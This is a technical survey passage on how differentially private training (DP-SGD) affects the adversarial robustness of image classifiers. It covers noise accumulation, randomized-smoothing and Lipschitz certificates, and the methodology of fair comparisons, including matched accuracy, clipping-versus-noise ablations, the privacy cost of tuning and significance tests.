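This happens because the activation function is almost flat near zero and becomes a straight line with a slope of 1 above a threshold κ. A neuron that responds only weakly to the useful feature has a tiny gradient, so it learns the feature very slowly. Ordinary gradient descent instead fits the training set by memorizing the random patches. Its training loss becomes very small, but its test error remains at least 11%. Privacy noise can push a neuron past κ, where it learns the feature much faster. With this noise and early stopping, the test error is at most 1%.

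This happens only when the feature is too weak to be learned by ordinary training but strong enough to be learned by noisy training. Shi and colleagues also ran simulations with 1,000 training examples and patches of 2,000 numbers. With the most random data they tried, the noisy network reached 95% accuracy and the ordinary one 75%. With the least random data, both reached almost 100%.

Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, reach a less favorable conclusion in a similar setting. They find that private training needs a stronger feature, relative to the randomness in the data, than ordinary training does. Xu and Chen regard the result of Shi and colleagues as complementary to their own, because Shi and colleagues' result applies to data with very many dimensions and Xu and Chen's applies to data with a moderate number.

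Neither Shi and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues include clipping in their analysis. Shi and colleagues' results also cover only unmodified test examples. Higher natural accuracy raises the upper limit on robust accuracy, but the noise that pushes a neuron past the threshold remains in the weights, where an attacker may be able to use it.

### The noise as a random walk

Ding and colleagues write each trained weight vector as a sum of four parts: its starting value, what it learned about the feature, what it memorized from the random patches, and all the privacy noise added during training. This leftover noise is a random walk, and its size is easy to estimate for a linear layer.

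The example below uses a layer like the one in the CIFAR-10 experiment. It has 4,096 inputs and is trained with batches of 1,024 images, momentum of 0.9, a learning rate of 4 and R = 0.1, so ηR = 0.4. Tramèr and Boneh chose these values. The noise multiplier is 3, and training lasts 2,400 steps, or about 49 passes over the 50,000 training images. The attacker changes the layer's inputs directly, with an l-infinity budget of 4/255.

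1. Each step adds noise with a standard deviation of ηRσ/B = 0.4 × 3/1,024 = 0.00117 to every weight.
2. Over 2,400 steps, this grows by a factor of √2,400 ≈ 49, to 0.0574.
3. Momentum repeats each draw in later steps at 0.9 times its previous strength. The repeats add up to a factor of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, giving 0.574.
4. The difference between two logits depends on the difference between two weight vectors, v. Its noise is √2 times as large, or 0.812 per coordinate.
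5. The average absolute value of such a number is √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 times its standard deviation, or 0.648. Over 4,096 coordinates, ‖v‖₁ is about 2,650.
6. The attack can change the logit difference by γ‖v‖₁ = (4/255) × 2,650 ≈ 42.

With ηR = 1/64, or 0.0156, every number in the calculation is 25.6 times smaller, so the attack can change the logit difference by about 1.6. To withstand that change, the layer has to assign the true class about five times the probability of its rival. To withstand a change of 42, the ratio has to be e⁴², which is more than a billion billion.

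An l2 attack with a budget of 0.5 does less damage. It can change the logit difference by γ‖v‖₂, which is about 26 for ηR = 0.4 and 1.0 for ηR = 1/64.

The noise multiplier is a round number chosen for illustration. By Abadi and colleagues' rough scaling rule, this run would have an ε of about 1.7. A multiplier of 2.5 would raise ε to about 2 and lower the first result from 42 to 35.

### What the calculation assumes

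The calculation assumes that training does not correct the noise. In practice, noise that causes mistakes on training images produces gradients that counteract it. This correction should be strongest in directions along which the features of real images vary a lot. In directions where they hardly vary, the noise causes few mistakes and can keep building up, but an attacker can still move the inputs in those directions. This may explain how a private layer with ηR = 0.4 kept a natural accuracy of about 93% while losing almost all of its robust accuracy.

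The calculation also leaves out everything the layer has learned, including its margins. If raising ηR enlarged the learned weights and the noise by the same factor, robustness wouldn't change. Raising ηR reduces robustness if the noise grows faster than the margins, which is plausible once the layer classifies most training images correctly. If ηR is very small, the layer learns too little. In Bu and Zhang's learning-rate test, robust accuracy also fell at rates below 1/64.

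The figures of 42 and 1.6 apply only to attacks on the layer's inputs. If the attacker changes pixels instead, the damage depends on how far those changes move the features that the earlier layers compute.

Weights that don't change during training receive no noise. Xu and Chen froze the least important weights of a private LeNet in stages. Natural accuracy on MNIST rose from 95.11% to 96.71% at ε = 1, but they don't report an attack on the frozen network.

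### Does ηR explain the conflicting results?

The random walk may reconcile several of the experiments. This is an inference from published results, and nobody appears to have tested it directly.

The noise in every update scales with ηR, the product of the learning rate and the clipping threshold. According to *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026), methods that bring all gradients to about the same length likewise absorb R into the learning rate.

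Boenisch and colleagues varied σ and raised R from 1 to 10 while keeping the learning rate at 0.05, so ηR rose from 0.05 to 0.5. With a fixed learning rate, batch size and number of steps, the accumulated noise is proportional to σR. Ranking their private networks by σR almost perfectly ranks them by fragility. On the custom network, the Boundary Attack's success within distance 1 rises from 21.6% at σR = 1.3 to 98.3% at 20, then falls to 93.6% at 30. On LeNet, the order has one small reversal near the bottom. The attack's success rate was 26.0% on the custom network with σ = 3 and R = 1, and 26.6% on the one with σ = 1.3 and R = 3, which had a similar noise level.

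Boenisch and colleagues trained some networks with clipping but no noise, which helps to separate the effects of the two. In these networks, raising the clipping norm R from 1 to 10 changed the attack's success rate by only about three percentage points, upward on LeNet and downward on the custom network. A large clipping norm therefore seems to reduce robustness mainly by increasing the noise.

Bu and Zhang's fragile private layers fit the same pattern. They were trained with settings chosen for natural accuracy, which had ηR between 0.25 and 0.5, while most of the settings chosen for robustness had ηR of 1/64 or 1/32. The effect of the privacy budget also fits, since raising ε reduces the noise. At ηR = 0.4, raising ε from 2 to 8 increased robust accuracy at 4/255 from 0.03% to 28.09%. In the robust settings, where the noise was already small, the same change added only about two percentage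 points.

The exception is ε = 2, where the listed ηR of 0.25 is probably a misprint. The layer's natural accuracy of 89.69% also suggests this, since it is close to the 89.45% that Bu and Zhang report for a rate of 1/64 and well below the 92.54% they report for a rate of 1/4.

### Where the explanation falls short

Bu and Zhang's natural layers, trained without privacy noise, also became less robust at high learning rates, so noise can't be the whole explanation. The natural layers' robust accuracy at 2/255 fell from about 80% to 42%, while the private layer's fell from 81% to 27%, so noise may have made an existing problem worse.

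Fashion-MNIST is harder to explain, because its private networks also had ηR = 0.4, yet all three were more robust than the natural one. The batch size B, which was 2,048 instead of 1,024, may be part of the reason. Tramèr and Boneh found that for a fixed privacy budget and number of epochs, the required noise multiplier grows roughly as √B. But a larger batch also means fewer steps, and the noise in each step is divided by B. Together, these effects make the accumulated noise roughly proportional to ηR/B.

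By that measure, the Fashion-MNIST networks had half as much noise as the fragile CIFAR-10 layers with ηR = 0.4, but about 13 times as much as the robust layer with ηR = 1/64. They were also convolutional networks with every layer trained, so noise in one layer passes through the others. The same ηR may therefore harm one network but not another. For adaptive optimizers such as RMSprop, R largely cancels, so the learning rate alone replaces ηR as the measure of noise.

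To test directly whether noise is the main cause of fragility, researchers could train the same layer at several values of ηR, with and without noise, while keeping the clipping, batches and number of steps the same. They could then compare the margins with γ‖v‖₁ for each pair of runs. If noise is the main cause, ‖v‖₁ should grow much faster than the margins in the noisy runs, and the clipped runs without noise should keep most of their robustness at ηR = 0.4.

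## Can a certificate settle what attacks cannot?

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size changes the prediction. It is a lower bound because an image without a proof may still be robust.

Together, the upper bound from attacks and the lower bound from certificates can show which of two networks is more robust. Suppose network A keeps 70% accuracy under attack and network B keeps 60%. If certificates guarantee A at least 62%, A is more robust, however weak the attacks were. If they guarantee A only 40%, either network could be more robust. The comparison is valid only if both bounds apply to the same networks, norm and perturbation budget, and most of the certificates available for private networks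 don't meet that condition.

### How randomized smoothing works

The most widely applicable certificate comes from randomized smoothing, which builds a new classifier on top of an existing network. To label an image, the new classifier adds random noise to many copies of it, runs each copy through the network and returns the most common label. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method under the name PixelDP. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) later proved the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise.

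A small perturbation of the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. A large majority for one label therefore can't disappear at once. Cohen and colleagues proved that the winning label stays the same for every perturbation with an l2 length below

radius = ν × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here ν is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value, and p is the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. (The papers write σ for ν, but σ is the noise multiplier of DP-SGD here.)

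Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Classify 10,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above 50%, put it into the formula. Otherwise, give no certificate.

Suppose ν = 0.25 and 9,000 of the 10,000 copies get the label "cat". The lower bound on p is about 0.890, Φ⁻¹(0.890) is about 1.23, and the radius is 0.25 × 1.23 ≈ 0.31. With 99.9% confidence, no perturbation with an l2 length below 0.31 can change the smoothed classifier's answer.

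The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is only 0.9993, and the radius is 3.2ν, or 0.80 in this example. Using 100,000 copies raises the limit only to 3.8ν.

### Certified accuracy after private training

In *Augment then Smooth*, Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023) applied this procedure to natural and private networks. They trained small convolutional networks from scratch on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. All the private networks had ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001.

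They also trained private networks on noisy images. For each training image, they made one or two copies with Gaussian noise, averaged the gradients of the original and its copies, and then clipped the average and added privacy noise as usual. Since clipping comes after averaging, one training image can't contribute more than R to the sum, so the extra copies don't weaken the privacy guarantee. Smoothing the finished network doesn't weaken the guarantee either, because it doesn't use the training data again.

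The table shows certified accuracy in percent at an l2 radius of 0.25.

| Dataset | Smoothing noise ν | Natural | DP-SGD | DP-SGD with noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 83.6 | 88.3 | 95.7 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 31.8 | 50.0 | 94.7 |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 10.7 | 10.4 | 85.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 55.5 | 53.2 | 75.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.5 | 34.9 | 29.8 | 73.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.0 | 21.2 | 13.5 | 65.4 |
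| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 9.5 | 3.3 | 41.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 9.7 | 9.8 | 35.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 5.9 | 25.4 |

Training on noisy copies affected certified accuracy far more than privacy did. On CIFAR-10 with ν = 0.25, it raised the private network's certified accuracy from 3.3% to 41.8%, while natural accuracy without smoothing fell only from 89.74% to 87.61%. More elaborate methods added little. Replacing the random copies with adversarial ones gave 44.3%, and two other changes to the loss gave about the same result as plain noise.

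Neither natural training nor plain DP-SGD consistently gives better certificates. The private network is clearly ahead on MNIST at the two lower noise levels, and the natural one is ahead on Fashion-MNIST at all three. Wu and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD doesn't always give worse certificates than natural training, but that neither gives good ones without further measures.

The table has no naturally trained network that also learned from noisy copies, so it can't show how much privacy lowers certified accuracy when both networks are prepared for smoothing.

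### A low score can mean poor accuracy under noise

The noise in smoothing is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. With ν = 0.25, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical l2 length of about 14, which is 55 times the radius of 0.25 in the table. Cohen and colleagues point out that a network trained only on clean images may not learn to classify images with this much noise. If it doesn't, its certified accuracy will be low even if small adversarial perturbations rarely cause it to misclassify images.

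The CIFAR-10 scores suggest that this happened. At ν = 0.5, the natural and private networks have certified accuracies of 9.7% and 9.8%, just below the 10% that a classifier would get by giving every noisy image the same label. The natural network's average certified radius, 0.092 over the whole test set, is further evidence. If only about a tenth of the images contribute to it, their average is around 0.9. A naturally trained CIFAR-10 network would be unlikely to withstand perturbations that large on images it had recognized, since MadryLab's naturally trained network kept only 0.28% accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.5.

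Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can rank the same kinds of network differently. On Fashion-MNIST, Wu and colleagues and Bu and Zhang both took their private settings from Tramèr and Boneh, and their private networks have nearly the same natural accuracy (85.87% and 85.95%). Bu and Zhang's private network with ε = 2 beat the natural one by 22 points under an l2 attack with a budget of 0.5. In the certified scores at a radius of 0.25, the natural network leads by 2 points. The two tests use different budgets, but they also measure different things. The attack looks for a small perturbation that fools the network, while the certificate depends on how consistently the network labels very noisy images.

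### Which classifier, and which norm?

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the network that PGD attacks. Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about the underlying network. That network could have an adversarial example next to the original image, and the certificate would still hold as long as the network labels most noisy copies of the image correctly. The smoothed classifier can therefore have high certified accuracy even if the network itself has a robust accuracy of zero.

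Two-class linear classifiers are an exception. Smoothing leaves all their predictions unchanged, and if p is known exactly, the formula gives the true distance to the decision boundary.

The l2 radius is also a poor guide to an l-infinity budget of 4/255. On CIFAR-10, a guarantee against every such perturbation needs an l2 radius of 0.87. With ν = 0.25 and 10,000 copies, the largest possible radius is 0.80, so this procedure couldn't certify any image at 4/255, however robust the classifier. The problem is smaller on MNIST, which needs a radius of only 0.44. Newer smoothing methods haven't removed the limit. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still describes certified radii under l-infinity attacks as inherently small.

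### Smoothness around individual images

Wu and colleagues also measured how smoothly their networks behave around each test image, without smoothing. This part of the study is closer to the question of how DP-SGD changes a network. They used three measures:

- the length of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels;
- the largest curvature of the loss, from its Hessian;
- the local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in the network's features relative to the change in the image.

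For the third, they took the features just before the final layer and used a PGD-style search over nearby images x′ to find the largest value of

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞

On MNIST, most images had smaller loss gradients in the private network than in the natural one. But the private network's gradients formed two groups, one with very large values. Wu and colleagues suggest that clipping causes this. Unusual images tend to produce large gradients during training, and clipping reduces their influence, so the private network may never learn them properly. Training with noisy copies shifted the gradients toward smaller values.

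Images with larger certified radii had smaller values on all three measures, and the local Lipschitz constant tracked the radius most closely. This is a correlation, and none of the measures accounts for the margin. The Lipschitz constant also depends on the scale of the features, which can change without affecting any prediction.

The two groups could help explain why robustness curves cross. A private network that is smooth around most images and steep around a few would misclassify those few under small perturbations and the others only under larger ones. Bu and Zhang's MNIST curves under l2 attacks have roughly this shape. Testing this explanation would require checking whether the images with large gradients fail first under a strong attack, but Wu and colleagues report only FGSM.

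On MNIST with ν = 0.5, the most common certified radius in their results for the private network trained on noisy copies is 1.6. This is also the largest radius that 10,000 copies can certify at this noise level (3.2 × 0.5), so the votes were nearly unanimous and the true radius could be larger.

### PixelDP does not protect training data

The name PixelDP has caused some confusion. Lecuyer and colleagues treat a single image as the database and its pixels as the records. Differential privacy then limits how much a small change to the pixels can alter the distribution of the network's outputs, and that is a statement about robustness. They add noise to the image or to an early layer, average the network's scores over many draws, and certify the top label if

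top score > e^(2a) × runner-up's score + (1 + e^a) × b

where a and b play the roles of ε and δ for changes to the pixels. With a = 0.5, b = 0.05 and a runner-up's score of 0.15, the top score has to exceed 0.54.

PixelDP does not protect the training images, which the network can still memorize. Lecuyer and colleagues call their use of differential privacy "completely different and orthogonal" to protecting the training set, and *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) makes the same point.

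The vocabulary still makes this mistake easy. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) states clearly that PixelDP protects predictions and not training data, yet its tables call the networks without noise "non-private" baselines. Other recent papers connect privacy and robustness in different ways. *Robust Privacy* (2026) uses smoothing certificates to provide privacy at prediction time. *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) uses tools from robustness verification to limit how much a training record can affect the weights. The resulting privacy guarantees do not cover altered test images.

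### Certificates for the private network itself

Some private networks have a certificate that covers the network PGD would attack. Béthune, Masséna and colleagues (2023), in *DP-SGD Without Clipping*, train networks whose layers can't magnify changes to their inputs beyond a fixed factor. If the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of ℓ, meaning that the l2 length of a change in the logits is at most ℓ times that of the change in the image, its answer can't change within an l2 radius of

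(largest logit − second-largest logit) / (ℓ√2)

With ℓ = 1 and top logits of 3.0 and 2.5, the certified radius is 0.35. Computing it requires no noisy copies of the input, and the guarantee holds with certainty. The same design limits each example's gradient during training, so the privacy noise can be set without clipping each gradient.

Béthune and colleagues plot privacy, accuracy and certified robustness for networks trained on CIFAR-10 without pretraining, and conclude that privacy and robust decisions don't necessarily conflict. Ordinary networks trained with DP-SGD get no certificate in this comparison, because nothing limits their Lipschitz constant. The results therefore show that a private network can have guaranteed robustness, but not whether private training raised or lowered it. Training the same constrained architecture with and without privacy would test this more directly,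 since attacks and certificates would then apply to the same networks.

The closest recent work, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026), combines DP-SGD with noise at prediction time and certifies answers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against an attacker who changes both some training examples and the test image. Private training contributes to this robustness by limiting how much the altered training examples can affect the result. But the guarantee applies to the most likely answer over the randomness of training and prediction, so it doesn't certify any single trained network. No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to use certificates to compare DP-SGD with natural training on otherwise identical networks.

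## How should two training procedures be compared fairly?

Robustness certificates haven't settled whether private training helps or hurts, so researchers still have to compare networks by attacking them. Even a perfect attack can't show why one network is more robust than another. If the two also differ in pretraining, architecture or tuning, those differences may fully explain the result.

### Differences that look like an effect of privacy

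The most common problem is unequal natural accuracy, because a private network's robust accuracy can be low merely because its natural accuracy is low. The attack's success rate, the share of correctly classified images that it flips, avoids this problem but introduces a different bias. In Bu and Zhang's learning-rate test at 2/255, the most robust private layer has 89.45% natural and 81.03% robust accuracy, so the success rate is 9.4%. The most robust natural layer has 94.31% natural and 79.57% robust accuracy, so the success rate is 15.6%. But the natural layer also classifies some harder images correctly, and those may be the easiest to flip. Comparing the two only on images that both classify correctly removes this bias.

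Pretraining and the choice of layers to train afterwards also matter. In July 2026, Torp, Smith and Breuer tested face-recognition networks with defenses against model inversion, an attack that reconstructs what the people in the training data look like. Unlike differential privacy, these defenses don't limit what one training record can contribute, but the study, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, shows how much a design choice can change robustness. One defense, TL-DMI, starts from an ImageNet network and freezes its early layers. Under AutoAttack at an l-infinity budget of 0.0005, the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-152 fell from 95.8% to 89.9%, while that of the partly frozen one fell from 91.1% to 0%. Someone who compared a partly frozen private network with a fully trained natural one could easily mistake such a gap for an effect of privacy.

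Private training often requires a change in architecture. Many image classifiers use batch normalization, which rescales each example's activations by the mean and variance of the whole batch. One example can then affect the gradients of all the others, so clipping each gradient no longer limits that example's influence, and standard DP-SGD loses its privacy guarantee. The usual replacement is group normalization, which uses only the example's own activations. If the natural network keeps batch normalization, the two networks differ in architecture as well as training procedure.

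Researchers also choose architectures that suit private training. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) uses a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 because networks with fewer, wider layers have tolerated privacy noise better than deeper, narrower ones. That choice may favor the private network, so the comparison is worth repeating on an architecture that suits natural training. *VanillaBench* (2026) applies the same-architecture rule to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, its directly matched robust networks are 4.8 to 7.8 points lower in natural accuracy than ordinary networks with the same architecture.

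In Wu and colleagues' smoothing experiments, augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) had a larger effect on certified accuracy than privacy did. If only one of two networks trains on cropped, flipped or noisy copies, the comparison may mostly measure the effect of augmentation.

Comparing networks after the same number of epochs can cause a subtler error. The natural network may have overfitted while the private one is still underfitting, so an apparent effect of privacy could come from having learned less. Torp and colleagues included a useful control for this, an undefended network that they stopped early. The table shows how often a separate network recognized the right person in the reconstructed faces.

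| ResNet-152 on FaceScrub | Natural accuracy | Recognized reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 95.8% | 88.1% |
| No defense, stopped early | 91.7% | 63.4% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 16.3% |

Without the early-stopped network for comparison, TL-DMI would seem to lower the rate by 72 points, but early stopping alone lowers it by 25. The same control would help in a robustness study, where comparing a private network with a natural network trained with early stopping could reveal how much of the private network's behavior comes from underfitting.

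Finally, the two networks' settings may have been chosen for different goals or by searches of different sizes. Tuning one network for robustness and the other for accuracy can reverse the ranking, as Bu and Zhang's results show. Even when the goal was the same, they searched over the learning rate and the clipping norm for private layers, but only the learning rate for natural ones. A larger search is more likely to find a good setting, or one that scores well by chance.

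### Matching accuracy

Robustness may come with some loss of accuracy whatever the training method. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that the two conflict in a simple setting in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). If a private network has lower natural accuracy and higher robust accuracy than a naturally trained one, natural training might therefore be able to produce the same trade-off. The obvious test is to compare networks with equal natural accuracy.

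Bu and Zhang's learning-rate test can't provide this comparison because its natural and private layers don't overlap in accuracy on unmodified images. Every natural layer is above 93%, while no private layer exceeds 92.70%. The most robust private layer beats the most robust natural one by 1.46 points under attack but is 4.86 points less accurate on unmodified images. The test doesn't show how robust a natural layer with 90% accuracy on unmodified images would be. Its accuracy under attack at 2/255 might be 85%, which would make the private layer look poor, or only 75%.

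Filling the gap would take little compute. The lowest learning rate tested for natural training was 1/32, and lower rates or fewer epochs should eventually bring natural accuracy down to 90%. Early stopping, stronger regularization and a smaller training set can also produce a network with 90% accuracy. Each method may give a different robust accuracy, so it is better to try several than to treat one network as representative of all natural networks with 90% accuracy.

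Comparing one matched pair isn't enough either, because networks with nearly the same natural accuracy can differ greatly in robustness. The natural layers trained at learning rates of 1/32 and 2 have natural accuracies of 94.23% and 94.21%, but robust accuracies of 79.32% and 41.75%. A researcher could reach very different conclusions by choosing one or the other as the baseline.

The solution is to compare the best robust accuracy that each kind of training achieves at each level of natural accuracy. This is the accuracy-robustness frontier. For someone choosing a classifier, natural accuracy works as a minimum requirement, and the layers in the learning-rate test give these results, in percent:

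| Natural accuracy of at least | Best private robust accuracy | Best natural robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | 81.03 | 79.57 |
| 90 | 80.96 | 79.57 |
| 91 | 78.87 | 79.57 |
| 92 | 72.77 | 79.57 |
| 92.6 | 26.97 | 79.57 |
| 94 | none | 79.57 |
| 94.5 | none | 55.87 |

Private training leads slightly if 90% natural accuracy is good enough, and natural training leads if the requirement is 91% or more. The private layer with 91.27% natural and 80.20% robust accuracy from Bu and Zhang's larger search would move the crossover slightly higher. (If their attack changed features instead of pixels, these numbers don't describe robustness to altered photographs, but the method of comparison is the same.)

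A frontier is reliable only if the search covered a wide enough range of settings. If the best score lies at the edge of that range, the search should extend beyond it. Each attack budget also needs its own frontier, since the most robust setting at 2/255 may not be the most robust at 4/255.

### Four kinds of training

DP-SGD differs from ordinary training in two ways, clipping and noise, and a comparison of two networks can't separate them. Four versions can. This example uses invented robust accuracies:

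| Training | Clipping | Noise | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | no | no | 50% |
| Clipping only | yes | no | 56% |
| Noise only | no | yes | 48% |
| DP-SGD | yes | yes | 44% |

Comparing only the first and last rows would show that private training lowers the score by six points. All four rows show that clipping alone raises it by six points, while noise lowers it by two points without clipping and by 12 with it. The extra ten-point loss is an interaction, meaning that the effect of noise depends on whether clipping is used.

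An interaction like this is plausible. *Inference and Interference* (2023) compares the four versions on training loss and natural accuracy and finds that combining clipping and noise gives the worst results, because clipping makes it harder for training to recover from the noise. The paper doesn't test adversarial robustness.

None of the main robustness studies includes all four versions. Boenisch and colleagues trained networks naturally, with clipping only and with DP-SGD, but not with noise only. Tursynbek and colleagues varied the clipping but kept the noise fixed, so all of those networks had noise. Separating clipping from noise has worked well in research on data leakage. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), clipping alone cut successful extractions of training data from 831 to 364 out of 2,400 for one model, but raised them from 175 to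 218 for another. Adding noise had a stronger and more consistent effect.

In a noise-only run, the same amount of noise as in DP-SGD may do almost nothing, because the gradients aren't clipped. If a typical gradient has length 5 and the clipping threshold R is 0.1, clipping shrinks the gradient to a fiftieth of its size, so without clipping the same noise is 50 times weaker relative to the gradient. A second noise-only run with proportionally more noise would show whether the relative or the absolute amount matters.

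The versions without a privacy guarantee can still be useful. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) adds gradient noise without clipping to several training methods, including adversarial training, for uses where privacy isn't needed. All four versions should get the same tuning rule, with the same number of trials and the same score to maximize. Giving them all one learning rate would be unfair, because clipped gradients are smaller and usually need a higher one.

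### Fixed or retuned settings

Researchers who vary the privacy budget face a similar choice between keeping the other settings fixed and retuning them at each ε. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues, 2026) compares private optimizers both ways. With fixed settings, an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate did better than DP-SGD under strict privacy. With retuning, the two were about equal in theory. The results differ because DP-SGD's best learning rate is proportional to ε, while that of the sign-based method hardly depends on it. A DP-SGD learning rate tuned at ε = 8 is therefore about four times too high at ε = 2.

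Their study concerns training loss and test loss, but Bu and Zhang's CIFAR-10 results show the same kind of difference in robust accuracy at 4/255. With one learning rate and clipping norm for all three privacy budgets, robust accuracy rose by 28 points between ε = 2 and ε = 8. When Bu and Zhang searched for the most accurate settings at each ε, the three scores were within four points of each other. The privacy budget seems to matter much less when the settings are tuned for each ε.

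Training settings can reasonably be either held fixed or retuned for each privacy budget. Fixed settings show the effect of tightening the budget and changing nothing else, while retuned settings show what is achievable at each budget. Supporting the claim that privacy itself limits robustness requires retuned settings.

### Tuning spends privacy

Retuning weakens the privacy guarantee of differentially private training, which isn't a concern for natural training. Every training run on private data can reveal something about the data, and so can the choice of the best run. By Abadi and colleagues' rough scaling rule, ε grows with the square root of the number of steps, so nine runs with ε = 2 each have a combined ε of about 6. To keep the total at 2, each run would need about three times as much noise. *DC-SGD* (2025) notes that most existing work ignores the privacy loss from tuning.

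There are cheaper ways to search. Mohapatra, Sasy and colleagues, in *The Role of Adaptive Optimizers for Honest Private Hyperparameter Selection*, describe a method by Liu and Talwar:

1. Pick a random setting from the list, train a network with it privately, and score the network.
2. Stop with a small fixed probability, and otherwise go back to step 1.
3. Release only the network with the best score.

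In Mohapatra and colleagues' analysis, this uses about five times the privacy budget of a single run. It worked better than adding up the budgets of all the runs when there were many settings to try, but worse when there were few. Their grid for DP-SGD had 40 settings (ten learning rates and four clipping norms), while DP-Adam needed only four. With a later method by Papernot and Steinke, the total budget grows only logarithmically with the number of repetitions, according to *Adapting to Linear Separable Subsets with Large-Margin in Differentially Private Learning* (2025). *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) instead sets the learning rate and clipping norm automatically, so a single run is enough.

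CIFAR-10 and similar public datasets contain no private data to protect, so it is reasonable to study how DP-SGD affects robustness without counting the hyperparameter search toward the privacy budget. The stated ε then covers only the final run. If the search used real medical images, ε would have to cover it too, and the same robust accuracy could not be reached at the stated ε. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that test data can also be private, so measuring robust accuracy on real patients' images needs a privacy budget as well.

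The stated ε doesn't fully describe privacy either. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) reports that commonly recommended ways to improve accuracy at a fixed ε, such as larger batches, higher learning rates and more steps, can increase measured leakage. Two private networks with equal ε may therefore differ in practical privacy as well as robustness.

### Choosing settings with the attack that gives the final score

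Bu and Zhang used PGD at 2/255 to select their most robust settings and then reported scores under the same attack, which inflates the results.

Picking the best of many settings can inflate a procedure's measured robustness by luck. Suppose that 40 settings all have a true robust accuracy of 70%, and a researcher measures each on 1,000 images. If the measurement errors were independent, the best of the 40 would score about 73%. The inflation is smaller when all the networks are tested on the same images, because their errors partly coincide, and with 10,000 images it is at most about one point. Scoring the chosen network on new images removes the inflation.

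A search can also find settings that defeat the attack without making the network more robust, and testing on new images doesn't fix this. Torp and colleagues tested NegLS, a defense that deliberately makes a network overconfident. At 8/255, the ResNet-152 version kept 78.2% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 0% under targeted APGD. Every other defense on the same architecture and dataset kept less than 1% under the cross-entropy attack, so a search that relied on that attack would have picked NegLS as the most robust. The final attack should therefore be stronger than the one used for tuning and should use at least one different loss.

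### How much of a difference is chance?

A robust accuracy of p measured on n images has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a measured rate of 69%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 images and 0.5 points with 10,000. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, which is about ±3 points with 1,000 images and ±1 point with 10,000.

When two networks face the same images, a paired test is more sensitive because it ignores the images on which they agree. In this made-up example with 1,000 images, network A scores 69% and network B scores 66%:

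| | B survives | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A survives | 600 | 90 |
| A fails | 60 | 250 |

Treating the two scores as independent gives the three-point difference a standard error of 2.1 points, so it could easily be chance. A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses only the 150 images on which the networks disagree. A is correct on 90 of them and B on 60. The standard error falls to 1.2 points, and if the networks were equally robust, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.4% of the time. Researchers can run a paired test only if they keep the result for each image.

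These calculations account for the choice of test images but not for the randomness of training, which a larger test set doesn't reduce. All training has some randomness, and in DP-SGD the privacy guarantee depends on it. The random batches and the noise differ from run to run, so two runs with identical settings can produce networks that differ in robustness. If robust accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and each kind of training is run five times, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The difference would have to be about three points to be convincing.

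By this standard, the private layer's 1.46-point lead at 2/255 is uncertain. If both scores come from the full 10,000 test images, the lead is 2.6 times its unpaired standard error, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain it. But Bu and Zhang don't report how much the scores vary between runs, and each layer is the best of several. Xu and Chen averaged their scores over three runs, which is a good start.

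### A recent test with AutoAttack

Torp and colleagues' work is one of the most thorough recent evaluations of robustness in networks designed to protect training data. Its results show what a modern evaluation detects and what can still go wrong, but they can't show how DP-SGD affects robustness.

At AutoAttack's usual budget of about 8/255, every network scored zero or close to it. Adding budgets of 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001 made the networks distinguishable, but all three are smaller than one brightness level (1/255, or about 0.0039), and the smallest is about a four-hundredth of a level. An ordinary image file can't store changes that fine. Scores at these budgets therefore measure how close the images are to a decision boundary, and are weak evidence about attacks that somebody could carry out with a saved picture.

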